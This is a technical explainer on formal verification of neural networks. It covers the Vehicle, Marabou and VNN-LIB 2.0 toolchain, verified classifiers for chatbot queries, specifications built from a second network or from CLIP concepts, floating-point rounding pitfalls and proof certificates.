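But NCubeV, unlike Marabou, could handle the v² in the cruise-control condition. The dosing case avoids this difficulty because concentrations add up and the peak is proportional to the dose, which makes the network's property linear even though the model of the body isn't. Many physical systems don't simplify this way. Daggitt and colleagues, whose team now includes Teuber, write that Vehicle can already express non-linear properties, but that the solvers that can check them don't yet support VNN-LIB 2.0, which Vehicle needs in order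 to use them.

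## Text and images, where the property has no formula over the inputs

In the dosing case, the developers could write down that the drug concentration must never exceed a limit. Nobody can write a comparable formula for "this sentence asks whether I am talking to a machine" or "there is a pedestrian in this picture". Daggitt and colleagues accept that, for this reason, Vehicle isn't easily applicable to language and vision.

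Images are easier than text in that only the formula for the property is missing. Every grid of valid brightness values is a picture, even if it only shows noise, and a compiler can undo the rescaling of pixels. With text, the formula is also missing, but in addition nobody can invert the embedding function that turns sentences into vectors, and most vectors correspond to no sentence.

The usual fallback is local robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network only has to behave well on inputs it will receive in practice, but nobody has an exact definition of that set, so people approximate it with small regions around known examples.

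### From a sentence to 30 numbers

In *NLP Verification* (2024), where NLP stands for natural language processing, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues tested how well this fallback works for text. Two of the colleagues, Daggitt and Komendantskaya, are Vehicle developers. The first task was for a chatbot to recognise when a user asks whether it is human, because proposed laws would require a truthful answer. The second was to recognise medical questions, so that the chatbot can decline to give advice. They had 6,800 example sentences for the first task, half of them questions about being a robot, and 2,917 for the second, about half of them medical.

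A sentence passes through two networks. The first is an encoder with 22 million parameters, trained to map sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors. The second is a classifier that takes 30 numbers and returns a score for each of two classes. It has 128 neurons in its hidden layer and only about 4,200 weights and biases.

The solver analyses only the classifier. The encoder has the same role as `normalise` in the car's specification, but no compiler can rewrite a property of sentences as a property of the encoder's outputs.

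Casadio and colleagues therefore build each region from examples. They start with one sentence and generate variants of it. Simple programs add typing errors ("Are you a robt?") and edit words ("Can u tell if you are a chatbot?"), and a language model rewords the whole sentence. The encoder turns the original and its variants into vectors. For each of the 30 numbers, the smallest and largest values among those vectors become the limits of a box. The verifier then checks whether any point in the box gets the wrong class.

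A box can include a lot of empty space around its points, so they first rotate the axes to make the box fit more tightly. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, would fit better still. They rule it out because the amount of computation grows as the number of points raised to half the number of dimensions. For seven sentences in 30 dimensions, that is 7¹⁵, or nearly five trillion.

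A solver might not need the hull's outline, though, because every point in the hull is a weighted average of the seven vectors. Graph editing like CAISAR's could in principle put the averaging in front of the classifier and let the solver search over the seven weights, which must be nonnegative and add up to 1.

### A correct proof about the wrong sentence

To see what can go wrong, suppose an encoder returns only two numbers, x and y, and the classifier answers "robot question" whenever x + y is greater than 0.9.

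| Sentence | Vector | x + y | Robot question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | (0.60, 0.40) | 1.00 | yes |
| Are you a machine? | (0.70, 0.55) | 1.25 | yes |
| Am I talking to a computer? | (0.80, 0.70) | 1.50 | yes |
| Are you a fan of robots? | (0.75, 0.45) | 1.20 | no |
| Is there a real person there? | (0.90, 0.60) | 1.50 | yes |

An engineer builds a box from the first three sentences, so x runs from 0.60 to 0.80 and y from 0.40 to 0.70. The smallest sum in the box is 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00, which is above 0.9, so the solver proves that the classifier answers "robot question" everywhere in the box.

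"Are you a fan of robots?" is also in the box, so the proof, though correct, guarantees that the classifier gets this sentence wrong. The classifier gets "Is there a real person there?" right, but the proof doesn't cover that sentence because it is outside the box.

Rotating the box would help exclude the question about being a fan. The first three points lie on a straight line, so a box aligned with them shrinks to a line segment, which leaves that question out. But it also excludes any paraphrase slightly off that line. If the encoder had put the fan question at (0.70, 0.55), the same point as "Are you a machine?", no shape could separate the two.

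Counterexamples are also harder to use than they were for the car. If the solver finds a violation at (0.72, 0.51), the engineer can't convert that vector back into text, and there may be no sentence that maps to it.

### How many paraphrases the boxes contain

Small regions are easy to verify but contain almost nothing. The table gives results on the robot questions for a classifier with ordinary training, verified with ERAN, a fast solver that overapproximates.

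| Region around each sentence | Regions verified | New variants inside any region |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cube, 0.05 in each direction | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Box around word edits | 1.80% | 47.67% |

For the medical questions, the solver verified 97.86% of the smallest cubes, but those cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. Reporting the percentage alone would make the result look excellent.

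The boxes do better than cubes of similar volume on both measures. Replacing ERAN with Marabou raised the share of verified boxes from 1.80% to 11.69%. Training the classifier on the worst point in each box, with a version of projected gradient descent, raised it to 45.12%.

The 47.67% that Casadio and colleagues describe as encouraging is based on every box, including those that no solver verified. A later experiment, which combined typing errors, word edits and rewordings, counted only verified boxes. With the best classifier, these boxes contained 21.65% of the variants of robot questions and 70.6% of the variants of medical questions.

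Those two figures are probably weak evidence about new paraphrases. The experiment counted 44,013 and 15,530 variants, the same numbers that were generated to build the boxes. A box contains every point used to build it, so the share of variants covered should be close to the share of boxes verified. With ordinary training, for example, Marabou verified 58.71% of the medical boxes, and those boxes contained 58.82% of the variants.

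Ordinary testing gives better evidence about unfamiliar wording. The classifier with ordinary training recognised 72% of the variants of robot questions from the test set, and the one trained on the boxes recognised 94%. But when the second classifier answered "robot question", it was right 83% of the time, compared with 95% for the first. Training on the boxes clearly helped, but this was shown only by testing and not proved.

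### How many contain something else

Casadio and colleagues also checked whether verified boxes contained variants of sentences from the other class. They found none for medical questions. For robot questions, at most 3 of the 3,400 boxes contained any, and 101 of 40,270 variants fell inside them. Marabou had verified only about 744 of those boxes, so the rate among verified boxes is closer to 0.4% than to the published 0.09%, but still low. One of these variants was "You a chump", from "Are you a chump?"

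This check covers only variants of sentences that were outside the class from the start, and it misses a more common error, in which a rewording loses the original sentence's meaning. The language model Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which has nothing to do with robots. Two people judged a sample of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions. One found that 20% no longer belonged to the class and the other found 24%, though they often disagreed about which ones.

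A box built from such a rewording necessarily contains a wrong sentence. Vicuna supplied an average of 3.6 rewordings per robot question, so a large share of the boxes could be affected. Casadio and colleagues tried discarding variants whose vectors pointed in a direction too different from the original's. This removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions, but the filter assumes that the encoder's vectors reflect meaning, which is one of the things in doubt.

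How much a wrong sentence matters depends on what the class is for. If the chatbot says "I am a machine" when nobody asked, the user is slightly puzzled. But if an engineer had verified a region as containing only harmless requests, the system would accept a dangerous request inside it as verified harmless.

### Guarantees for large language models

The classifier is tiny compared with a language model. Casadio and colleagues say α-β-CROWN can handle at most tens of millions of parameters, while BERT, an early and small language model, has about 110 million. They don't expect solvers to become able to verify language models, so they suggest placing a verified classifier in front of the language model. If the classifier recognises a robot or medical question, a simple program with fixed answers responds instead of the language model.

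When instructed to give a fixed reply to such questions, Vicuna scored 55% on robot questions and 64% on medical ones, on a measure that combines missed questions and false alarms. The best trained classifiers scored 93% and 95%. Vicuna dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a current model would need the classifier.

The guarantee from such a filter covers every sentence whose vector lies in a verified box, but nobody can list those sentences, so the guarantee is hard to describe. The proof is useful mainly before deployment, when it is least clear which sentences it covers, because once a sentence arrives, the developer can run the classifier on it and see the answer.

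Another method, randomised smoothing, has been applied to language models with billions of parameters. It adds random noise to the input many times, takes the most frequent answer, and calculates how far the input could change without altering that answer. The result holds only with a stated probability. In the work that Casadio and colleagues survey, the changes are mostly word substitutions, which can alter the meaning. For instance, replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

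Casadio and colleagues contributed the first language benchmark to the solver competition in 2024. The benchmark uses their boxes, so its score measures how many of them a solver verifies, not whether they contain the right sentences.

### A second network as the definition

For images, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using another network in place of the missing formula. Suppose a network receives pictures from a car's front camera and chooses between steering left, steering right, accelerating and decelerating. It should decelerate when there is a stop sign ahead. An engineer can train a second network to detect stop signs. In Vehicle's notation, with the simpler declarations left out, the property would look like this:

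```
@network
drive : Image -> Tensor Real [4]

@network
detector : Image -> Tensor Real [2]

seesSign : Image -> Bool
seesSign x = detector x ! stopSign > detector x ! noSign

brakes : Image -> Bool
brakes x = forall i . i != decelerate =>
  drive x ! decelerate > drive x ! i

@property
stops : Bool
stops = forall x . validImage x and seesSign x => brakes x
```

The property has become a relation between the outputs of two networks on the same input, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express. Xie and colleagues wrote their own language for such properties, NeSAL, and extended Marabou to accept several networks. (The survey by Cordeiro and colleagues lists NeSAL as having no implementation, but Xie and colleagues describe one and published its code.)

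If the solver proves the property, the driving network can fail to brake for a real stop sign only when the detector also misses it. So if the detector misses 1% of real stop signs, the driving network fails to brake for at most 1% of them. This guarantee is only as reliable as the tests of the detector. Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data from the driving network, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to miss the same signs. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference detectors.

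Running the detector in the car and braking whenever it reports a sign would give the same guarantee without a solver. The proof avoids running a second network in the car, but the solver has to analyse the detector too, so the detector must be small, whereas one running in the car could be as large as the hardware allows.

The detectors in the experiments were very small. For German traffic signs, Xie and colleagues reduced the pictures to 16 × 16 pixels and used detectors with three hidden layers of five neurons. The property required the main network to give the same answer as the detector whenever the detector recognised a certain sign. Their tool proved this for every traffic-sign network they tested. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every run except one, which reached the time limit.

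The result for traffic signs is surprisingly good, since the property covered every possible input, including noise, and nobody had trained the networks to agree. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution. Another possible explanation is that some detectors never output "yes", which would make the property true whatever the main network does. Xie and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the detectors, but one more query per detector would show whether any input produces a "yes".

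A property can also use a network to test whether a picture is realistic. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct its training images, and it usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. Xie and colleagues required the main network to be confident only on pictures that the autoencoder reconstructed well. The counterexamples for digits looked like random noise before they added this condition, but the ones they print with it look like digits, so an engineer could learn something from them. The property leaves out any realistic picture that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, so failures on that picture don't count.

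### Concepts from captions

Building a separate detector for every concept in a specification would take a lot of work, so *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes the concepts from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, and it gives a picture and a matching caption vectors that point in similar directions.

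Their specification language compares the strength of concepts. For example, "if the classifier answers truck, then wheels > ears" requires the concept of wheels to be stronger in the picture than that of ears. Checking such a rule can reveal a classifier that gives the right answer for a bad reason. To measure a concept's strength, they average CLIP's vectors for several captions about it, then take the cosine similarity between that average and the picture's vector.

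Using CLIP directly would require the solver to analyse CLIP's large picture encoder as well as the classifier. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by relating the two models' internal vectors. If z is the vector the classifier computes just before its final decision, they fit a matrix M and a vector d so that Mz + d is as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same picture, on average over a set of training pictures.

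This makes the comparison simple enough for a solver. Let w and e be the vectors for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1. Both cosines divide by the length of the picture's vector, so that length cancels, and "wheels > ears" becomes

(Mz + d) · (w − e) > 0.

This inequality is linear in z. The solver needs only the last part of the classifier, which turns z into a decision, and can ignore both encoders.

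But the solver's search may then include values of z that no picture produces, just as the text boxes contain vectors that match no sentence. The engineer must also trust CLIP's representation of wheels, the choice of captions, and the fit between the two models. M and d minimise the average error on the training pictures, which puts no limit on the error for any other picture.

Mangal and colleagues demonstrated the method on a large image classifier with ten classes and checked statistically that CLIP's concept strengths match human descriptions. Their language defines "the picture has concept A" as "A is stronger than every other concept on the list". One of their example specifications begins "if the picture has metallic and has wheels". Under that definition, the condition can never be true, because each concept would have to be stronger than the other. Every classifier therefore satisfies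 the specification. In practice, they compare a concept only with concepts irrelevant to the picture, which removes the contradiction but requires someone to choose the irrelevant concepts.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) follows this work and uses vision-language models to debug neural networks and analyze them while they run.

### Limiting the error of a camera

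A proof can avoid describing pictures by assuming only a limit on the sensor's error. The proof for the car in the crosswind assumes that each reading is within 0.25 metres of the true position, without specifying how the sensor works. The sensor could be a camera and a network that estimates the position from the picture, as long as the estimate is within that limit. Astorga, Hsieh and others call this kind of assumption a perception contract in a 2023 paper that Daggitt and colleagues cite.

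If the camera's estimate is never off by more than 0.4 metres, the controller's margin falls from 1.25 to 0.8 metres, by the formula from the car example. Vehicle can compile the new property as before, and the induction stays the same.

The remaining difficulty is proving the figure of 0.4 metres. A solver would need a formula for the picture that the camera takes at each position, in every kind of light and weather. Without one, the evidence has to come from tests. Daggitt and colleagues see Vehicle as complementary to research that obtains statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors.

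A statistical guarantee is hard to combine with a theorem about unlimited time. Suppose engineers test the camera on 3,000 independent pictures and find no error above 0.4 metres. They can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 pictures taken under the same conditions. At ten pictures a second, that still allows one every 100 seconds on average. A single large error might not push the car off the road, but the theorem assumes there are none, so its guarantee would no longer apply from then on.

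## What has been proved about the deployed network, and what is trusted

The theorem is that the car in the crosswind never leaves the road. To apply the theorem to a real car, an engineer also has to rely on a compiler, a solver, a file format and the computer in the car. The table lists these dependencies for the toolchain of Vehicle, Marabou and Agda.

| Link | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
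| The controller's property keeps the car on the road | proved | Agda checks the induction |
| Wind and sensor errors stay within their limits | assumed | measurements, at best |
| The queries match the specification | partly proved | a paper argument, Agda proofs about a core of the language, tests |
| Each query has one exact meaning | partly defined | VNN-LIB 2.0, once someone supplies a meaning for ONNX |
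| Neither query has a solution | assumed by Agda | Marabou's answer |
| The ONNX file computes what the trained network computes | assumed or tested | comparing outputs on sample inputs |
| Rounding makes no difference | assumed | none in general |
| The statement in Agda matches the specification | assumed | a paper proof of part of the translation |
| The car runs that file with the specified rescaling | assumed or tested | ordinary software tests |

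The table leaves out training because a mistake there couldn't produce a false theorem. If Vehicle compiled a wrong loss, the network would probably fail verification, which would waste time.

### Two statements about the compiler

Two of the Vehicle papers seem to conflict on whether anyone has proved the compiler correct. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues reported defining the meaning of Vehicle's core language and of the languages it compiles to for training and verification. They also reported proving in Agda that both kinds of compilation are sound, and that the loss and the queries for a property are equivalent "in some general sense". In a 2026 paper on the compilation algorithm, Daggitt and colleagues argue informally that the algorithm is sound and leave a fully formal proof to future work.

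The two statements are compatible if the Agda proofs cover only part of the compiler, which seems to be the case. In a March 2025 copy of their description of the Agda code, the developers mention a "core subset" of Vehicle that uses fractions for numbers, and they list quantifiers and uninterpreted functions as "currently missing". A specification refers to a network as an uninterpreted function, which has a type but no definition. If the description was complete, the proofs at that time couldn't cover `safe`, which begins with a `forall` and calls `controller`. The developers may have added both features since then.

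The equivalence between losses and queries can't mean that the best possible loss guarantees the property in every logic Vehicle offers, because in Łukasiewicz and Yager logic an "or" of two partly false statements can count as completely true.

Daggitt and colleagues next want a more ambitious proof that the algorithm preserves meaning for any network format. They would first define the meaning of the full specification language and of VNN-LIB 2.0 queries. The algorithm includes steps that a simple core language wouldn't need, such as solving for whole tensors and removing duplicate network calls.

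Even that proof would cover an algorithm, not the compiler itself, which is a large Haskell program. The code could still contain mistakes, like the missing brackets in the Rocq exporter. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) predicts that compilers for languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR will need certification in the long term.

For a small specification, an engineer could check the compiler's output instead of trusting it. The car's two queries total ten lines, and a few lines of algebra show that `safe` holds if neither has a solution. A proof assistant could check that algebra, so the compiler would not have to be correct in this one case. This wouldn't work for a specification with thousands of inputs, because the user would have to reason by hand about the numbers that Vehicle is supposed to hide.

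### The meaning of a query

A proof that a query has no solution is only useful if people agree on what the query means, and version 1.0 of VNN-LIB did not define this fully. VNN-LIB borrows from SMT-LIB, where a query contains the whole problem, but a VNN-LIB query is about a network in a separate ONNX file. ONNX has no formal semantics, so the query had none either. Version 1.0 also gave users no way to specify the number type. One solver could analyse the network with real numbers and another with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and they could give opposite answers that were each correct for the number type used.

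Roy and colleagues had to proceed without waiting for a definition of ONNX. The ONNX community set up a working group in 2024 to define a subset for safety-related systems, but by 2026 the group had not announced a release date. ONNX also keeps changing, so a definition tied to one version would soon be out of date.

Their solution is what they call a network theory, a list of everything VNN-LIB needs to know about a network format. Whoever supplies a theory has to define:

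- the numeric types, such as `float32`, and which numbers belong to each;
- what counts as a tensor and as a network, and which tensors a given network accepts and returns;
- how to refer to the output of a node inside a network;
- when two networks have the same structure;
- the function that each network computes, and how arithmetic and comparisons work on its numbers.

VNN-LIB 2.0 defines everything else in terms of these items. A query is true for a given set of network files if some choice of input tensors satisfies all its assertions. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda to check that the definitions fit together. This work is separate from the Agda proofs about Vehicle.

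Each version of ONNX's operations has its own theory. The query doesn't name the version, so the solver reads it from the network file. For now, a solver should report an error if two network files in one query use different versions. When ONNX adds a new number type, the theory needs updating, but not VNN-LIB itself. A theory could also describe PyTorch's own file format.

VNN-LIB 2.0 gives a query an exact meaning only if somebody fills in the theory. If the ONNX description of convolution is one sentence long, the author of a theory still has to decide what convolution computes, and a solver's developers could decide differently. The advantage is that they would then be disagreeing about a specific item on the list.

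This is the first of the car's two queries in the new language, without the opening line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (>= (+ Y[0] (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1])) 5.25))
```

The declaration describes only the network's inputs and outputs. The names `controller`, `X` and `Y` don't have to appear in the ONNX file, because the user matches the file to the declaration when starting the solver. An engineer can therefore re-export the network with different internal names without rewriting the query.

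### Several networks and hidden nodes

A query can declare any number of networks, each with several inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a picture and ten numbers describing it, and returns a box around an object and a score for each of 1,000 classes.

If two declarations refer to the same network, as in the monotonicity property for the car, the second can be marked `equal-to` the first. Both must use the same file, not just files that compute the same function. The mark `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both marks let a solver reuse results from one network when it analyses the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to make solvers drastically more efficient, but they don't report any timings.

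Quantised networks are another intended use of `isomorphic-to`, but VNN-LIB 2.0 never converts between number types, so both sides of a comparison must have the same type. If the original network returns `float32` numbers and its quantised copy returns integers, a query can't subtract one output from the other. The user would have to add a conversion to the copy or declare everything as `real`.

A query can also declare a hidden node, which names a tensor computed partway through a network. This could help with the concept rules of Mangal and colleagues, such as "wheels > ears". A solver checks these rules over internal vectors that perhaps no picture produces. If the query declared the internal vector as a hidden node, the solver could check the same rule over pictures instead. It would then have to analyse the whole classifier, which may be too large for it.

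No solver has to support all of this. The standard lets a program check which features a solver supports, so a solver for single networks can adopt version 2.0 and reject queries that need other features. The teams behind several leading solvers had committed to supporting the standard when Roy and colleagues wrote, and the organisers of the 2026 solver competition planned to use benchmarks in the new format.

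### Permission to ignore rounding

The car's query uses the type `real`, which ONNX doesn't have. ONNX has only types that a computer can store, such as `float32`, but most solvers treat the network as a function on the real numbers. Roy and colleagues didn't want to exclude these solvers from the standard or let them ignore rounding silently. Declaring every tensor in a query as `real` gives the solver explicit permission to ignore rounding, and whoever writes the query accepts that the result may be wrong for the network that runs.

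Roy and colleagues need only a small addition to the mathematics. Given a network theory and a way to read each network file as a function on real numbers, they construct a second theory whose only number type is `real`. All VNN-LIB definitions then apply to this second theory unchanged.

Vehicle treats all numbers as real, including in the queries that Daggitt and colleagues print. CAISAR's specifications use floating-point types, but this doesn't help if the solver treats the numbers as real.

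With `float32` in place of `real`, the car's query would describe the network more accurately but the road slightly less accurately. The solver would account for the network's rounding, but it would also round the sum in the last line, which is part of the requirement and which the car never computes. The resulting error is only about a millionth here. Still, a query can't mix the two types, so it can't express whether a network computed in `float32` satisfies a requirement stated over the real numbers.

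There is a deeper difficulty with `float32`. A network theory assigns each network one function, with one result for each input. A real computer may not behave like that, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, and ONNX doesn't fix the order. Cordeiro and colleagues list several ways in which the order or the method can change:

- A graphics processor or a multi-core chip splits a sum into parts, and this can make the results non-deterministic.
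- Software libraries choose among several algorithms for the same operation. Schlögl and others found that the choice for convolutions on graphics processors can vary.
- The program that runs the network may merge neighbouring layers to save time.
- Standard mathematical libraries round functions such as the exponential in different ways.

A solver that handled one order of operations perfectly would prove a property of one possible computer.

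### A safe controller that leaves the road

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but someone can design a network in which they aren't. Take a controller that computes s − 2s′, the formula that satisfies the car property perfectly, and add three neurons. The first always returns 1, the second adds 100,000,000 to it, and the third subtracts 100,000,000 again. Call the final result t, and let the network return

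s − 2s′ + 5(1 − t).

With real numbers, t is 1 and the extra term is zero. The property holds for every pair of readings, and a solver would be correct to report this. In 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the second neuron's result rounds to 100,000,000 and t is 0. The network then returns 5 more than it should. Whatever the wind and the sensor do within their limits, the car is at least 5 − 1.75 = 3.25 metres from the middle of the road at the next step, which is beyond the road's edge at 3 metres.

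A solver that calculates with 64-bit numbers wouldn't notice, because they can represent 100,000,001 exactly.

Cordeiro and colleagues cite Zombori and others, who built networks with backdoors that a solver can't detect if it ignores rounding. Jia and Rinard wrote an algorithm that searches for a floating-point input that violates a property already verified for real numbers. On some of the solver competition's benchmarks, solvers made the opposite error and reported counterexamples that don't exist for the network in floating-point arithmetic.

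Szász and colleagues showed at ICML 2025 that the problem extends to deployed networks. They found that a verifier can be sound in theory and still give a guarantee that fails in the environment where the network runs.

Most of this evidence comes from networks designed to fail, so it doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. This evidence matters most when the network comes from an untrusted source. For a network trained in-house, the likelier danger is a property that holds by a very small margin.

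An engineer could allow for rounding in the same way as for sensor error. If rounding can never change the car controller's output by more than r, it is enough to verify the property with 1.25 − r in place of 1.25. Finding r is harder. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum of 10,000 terms can be wrong by up to about 0.06% of the total of their absolute values, and r has to account for how such errors grow from layer to layer. Nothing in the Vehicle papers suggests that anyone has calculated r for the car.

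Integer arithmetic avoids part of the problem, because adding integers gives the same result in any order as long as the sums don't overflow. A network with 8-bit integer weights therefore behaves more consistently across machines. Verifying it requires different solvers, since methods based on real numbers don't apply directly. Some tools encode such networks as constraints on bits or as integer programs.

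### From the training program to the ONNX file

Somebody must first convert the trained network to ONNX. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, this conversion is unverified and largely manual. Most publications assume that a guarantee about the ONNX file extends to the original network.

If the car runs the ONNX file, the original network no longer matters, and Vehicle's hash can show that the file is still the one the solver analysed. If the engineers instead deploy the original or convert it again for a special chip, they need evidence that the deployed network agrees with the analysed file. They can test this by comparing outputs on many inputs, but testing can miss a rare difference.

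Differences between platforms aren't always small. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which repeating one training run on different platforms changed accuracy by 2.9%. In another, the difference was 6% for a whole image recognition system, including noise from the camera and image-processing software.

The most direct solution would be to verify the low-level code that runs. General software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC do this and account for floating-point arithmetic. But they struggle with code as large and complex as a neural network's, and the engineer would need the source code of every library involved. Cordeiro and colleagues consider automated testing more effective at present, though it can't prove that there are no errors.

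### What a certificate contains

Running the network on a counterexample is enough to check it, but a solver's answer of "no solution" covers infinitely many inputs, so it can't be checked this way. With a proof certificate, a small program called a proof checker can confirm that answer without repeating the solver's search.

A network with one ReLU neuron is enough to show the idea. It has an input x between −1 and 1, a neuron h = max(x, 0) and an output y = 2h − x, which is the absolute value of x. The query asks whether y can be 1.5 or more. The certificate divides the question into two cases, one for each way the neuron can behave:

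- **x ≥ 0, so h = x.** Adding y ≥ 1.5 to −x ≥ −1 gives y − x ≥ 0.5. But the network's equations give y − x = 0, so 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible.
- **x ≤ 0, so h = 0.** Adding y ≥ 1.5 to x ≥ −1 gives y + x ≥ 0.5. The equations give y + x = 0, which leads to the same contradiction.

In each case, the certificate only needs to list which inequalities to add and the number to multiply each one by. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever linear inequalities have no common solution. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, does the additions and checks that the result is a contradiction. Most of a solver's work is finding which neurons to split on and which inequalities to combine, and the checker doesn't have to repeat it.

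The number of cases can double with every neuron, so a certificate may be very long. Solvers keep it shorter by settling many neurons at once.

Marabou can produce certificates of this type for networks with ReLU and several other piecewise-linear activation functions. Two checkers exist for them. One is part of Marabou and is written in C++ with floating-point arithmetic, so a "contradiction" such as 0 ≥ 10⁻¹² might come from rounding alone. The other, which Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote in Imandra, uses exact arithmetic and is slower.

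### What certificates would remove from the list

The proof assistant currently has to trust both Vehicle and the solver, as Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper on proof assistants. If the solver produced a certificate and an exact checker verified it, the engineer could trust the checker instead of the solver. The checker would be a smaller program, ideally one that somebody has proved correct. If Marabou had a bug and wrongly reported "no solution", it couldn't produce a valid certificate, and the checker would reject the result.

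In the 2025 paper, Daggitt and colleagues describe exploring certificates as a replacement for the hashes that link Agda to the solver's result. A certificate refers to the network's equations, so a checker needs every weight, but Vehicle was designed to keep those weights out of the proof assistant. The checker could instead run as a separate program whose result Agda accepts. The proof would still depend on trusted external software, but the checker would be much smaller than Marabou.

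Certificates leave the other steps unchanged. A certificate shows that the car's queries have no solution, but someone still has to show that this implies `safe`. Daggitt and colleagues expect the formal proof about their compiler to provide this step, so that a certificate for the queries would also count as one for the specification in metres. The checker also depends on a correct reading of the ONNX file. The certificate is about a network that calculates with real numbers, so the controller with the three extra neurons would still receive a valid one.

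A checker written for one solver cannot check another solver's certificates. Roy and colleagues report that the community has proposed adding a standard certificate format to VNN-LIB.

### Nine axioms in the dosing proof

The file that Vehicle generated for the drug-dosing device, an example of what reaches a proof assistant today, contains nine axioms. Three (`safeFar`, `safeNear` and `nonNeg`) are about the network. The other six state facts about constants, for example that the absorption constant is positive and differs from the elimination constant. The same file defines these constants as 4.5 and 3.5, so Rocq could easily prove all six.

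Leaving them as axioms carries a small risk. Suppose an engineer entered 3.5 for both constants and exported the file without verifying it. Rocq would have an axiom that 3.5 differs from 3.5, and from this contradiction it would accept a proof of any statement about the patient. Verification would expose the mistake, because Vehicle evaluates comparisons between constants itself.

The comments at the top of the file list the versions of Vehicle and Rocq but not the solver, the network file or the version of ONNX. Someone who opened the file years later would know what the three network axioms state, but not which network they are about or how to check them again. Roy and colleagues stress that any verification result should record the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB it relies on.
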